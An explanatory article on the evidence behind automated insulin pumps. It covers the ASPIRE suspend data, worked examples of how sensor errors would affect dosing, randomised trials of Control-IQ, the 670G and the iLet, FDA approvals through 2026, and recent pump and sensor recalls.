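The FDA's summary of ASPIRE gives the average sensor readings around 1,438 two-hour stops at night. The table presents these averages as a single night, with the stop at 2 a.m. The last column shows roughly how a pump with automatic background insulin and a target of 120 would respond to the same readings. It is only a rough guide because Medtronic does not publish its algorithm.

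| Time | Reading (mg/dL) | Pump that only stops | Automated pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 139 | Programmed rate | Near the usual rate, because glucose is falling |
| 1 a.m. | 109 | Programmed rate | Reduces or stops insulin |
| 2 a.m. | 66 | Stops | Has already stopped |
| 3 a.m. | 70 | Still stopped | Still stopped, or almost |
| 4 a.m. | 93 | Resumes the programmed rate | Resumes gradually as glucose rises |
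| 5 a.m. | 145 | Programmed rate | Above the usual rate |
| 6 a.m. | 169 | Programmed rate | Above the usual rate; newer models may add a correction dose |

In practice, the readings would diverge once the pumps behaved differently. The automated pump would have cut the insulin before 2 a.m., so glucose might never have fallen to 66. A pump with predictive suspend and a low limit of 70 would have stopped insulin soon after 1 a.m. if it had projected the fall in a straight line.

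Individual readings varied widely around the average. When insulin resumed at 4 a.m., a third of the readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours later only 4 percent were, but 26 percent were above 200. Some of that rise may have come from people waking and eating rather than from the stop. Across all night-time episodes in ASPIRE, glucose four hours after an episode began averaged 162 mg/dL with threshold suspend and 140 without it, so the feature probably added about 20 mg/dL.

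If a pump can only stop insulin automatically, the wearer has to correct the resulting high glucose in the morning. This is the best argument for letting the pump deliver insulin automatically too, since it could then correct this side effect itself.

### Falsely high readings

Suppose the 6 a.m. reading of 169 is wrong and the wearer's real glucose is 80. Suppose also that one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL and they need 0.8 units an hour to keep it steady. The figures are invented.

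A pump whose only automatic action is to stop insulin keeps delivering the background 0.8 units an hour, and glucose stays near 80. The automatic stop doesn't help, but the wearer is no worse off than with an ordinary pump. An automated pump that doubles the background flow gives an extra 0.8 units over the next hour, enough to bring glucose down to about 40. One that gives a full correction dose, aiming for 120, delivers about one unit at once, enough to bring glucose down to about 30. At either level the wearer could have a seizure.

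Suppose the sensor reads 60 when the real glucose is 160. Either pump stops delivering insulin. Over two hours the wearer misses 1.6 units, and glucose rises by about 80, to 240. That is unhealthy, but the wearer can correct it at breakfast.

ASPIRE tested the risk of stopping insulin wrongly, but not the risk of giving it wrongly. It showed that the sensor was accurate enough to recognise many low readings, that the pump responded correctly, and that two hours without insulin rarely did serious harm. These findings matter for a pump that also delivers insulin automatically, because it too has to stop when glucose is low. But no pump in the trial gave extra insulin because of a high reading, so the trial could not show how often that would go wrong or how badly.

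According to the FDA's summary for the 670G, a falsely high reading could lead to too much insulin and also prevent the stops and alarms that protect against low glucose. The automatic stop is therefore not a reliable safeguard against a mistaken automated dose, because both depend on the same sensor. The wearer's symptoms and fingerstick tests are independent checks, but they are least useful during sleep.

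The FDA seems to have kept evidence for automatic stopping separate from evidence for automatic delivery. It called threshold suspend "the first step toward a fully autonomous system", but when it reviewed the 670G it used the ASPIRE data only to judge the risk of a needless stop. For automatic increases it had the sensor study and the trial without a control group, which were the right kind of evidence, though there was not much of it.

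### The randomised trials

Better evidence came in 2019 with the publication of the iDCL trial, which tested Tandem's Control-IQ. This system adjusts background insulin and can give a correction dose up to once an hour. It calculates the full correction but gives only 60 percent of it, which limits the harm from a wrong reading. The FDA authorised Control-IQ that December, with this trial as the main evidence.

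In an extension of the trial, published in 2020, researchers randomly assigned people who had used Control-IQ for six months either to keep using it or to switch to Tandem's predictive suspend. This comparison comes closest to measuring what automatic delivery adds to automatic stopping.

| Trial | People | Compared with | Time in target range, automated | Time in target range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
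| iDCL (2019) | 168 | Pump and sensor without automated dosing | 71% | 59% |
| iDCL extension (2020) | 109 | Predictive suspend | 68% | 60% |
| Australian trial of the 670G (2020) | 120 | Manual dosing with fingerstick tests | 70% | 55% |

In the extension, automatic delivery reduced high glucose without detectably increasing time below 54 mg/dL, the most worrying range of low readings. Nobody could have predicted this from the trials of automatic stopping.

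The Australian trial is less informative about automation because people in its control group had no continuous sensor readings to act on. In the main iDCL trial, one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the infusion set failed, a problem no algorithm can correct because the insulin does not reach the body.

These trials were still too small to measure rare severe episodes. A larger trial, published in 2022, randomly assigned 326 people to either the iLet, a pump that sets nearly all the doses itself, or their usual care. HbA1c fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the iLet and did not change with usual care. There were 17.7 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 people per year with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. This difference could easily be due to chance, as could the lack of a difference in the smaller trials.

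### Pumps in 2026

Medtronic added automatic correction doses with the MiniMed 780G, which the FDA approved in April 2023. The company's published trial of the software had 157 participants and, again, no control group. By then the general approach was much better supported because of the randomised trials of Control-IQ, although they tested a different algorithm. The FDA approved further changes to the 780G in April, August and December 2025.

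Two pumps that attach to the body without tubing were cleared in November 2026. The FDA cleared one, a version of Tandem's Mobi, through the 510(k) route, according to EconoTimes' *Tandem Reports FDA Clearance for Tubeless Mobi; Shares Rise 12%* (2026). The other, the MiniMed Fit, can be worn for up to seven days, according to MiniMed (2026), Medtronic's former diabetes business.

Meals are the main task left to the wearer. Food can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. A pump that waits for the sensor to show a rise therefore doses late, and a large dose to catch up may lower glucose too far after the meal. Automated systems still need people to announce meals and exercise, as Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a podcast for clinicians. The episode discusses new criteria, developed in work led by the charity Breakthrough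 T1D, for systems that would not need these announcements. The criteria apply to systems using any technology, including artificial intelligence or a second hormone.

Early results suggest that meal entry may become optional. In another episode of *Diabetes Dialogue*, Bellini (2026) describes a study in which 24 adults used MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm for three periods of three weeks, with and without announcing meals. The algorithm may be able to keep glucose on target without the announcements. A study of that size can show that the idea can work, but it would probably miss a dangerous dose that occurs only once in several years of use.

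Recalls have involved both too much and too little insulin. In 2020 the FDA put a recall of Medtronic's 600 series pumps, including the 670G, in its most serious class because a broken ring could let the insulin cartridge come loose. The company knew of 2,175 injuries and one death, though it had not shown that the ring caused them all. In 2025 Tandem warned that a wiring fault in the alarm speaker of some t:slim X2 pumps could stop insulin delivery, and reported 59 serious injuries.

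In the most troubling recent recall, Abbott warned in November 2025 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods, and said the fault might be connected to 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide. Some automated pumps use sensors from that family, but many people use the sensors without a pump and decide their own doses. A falsely low reading is safer than a falsely high one only if it ends, or somebody notices it, before the lack of insulin becomes dangerous.
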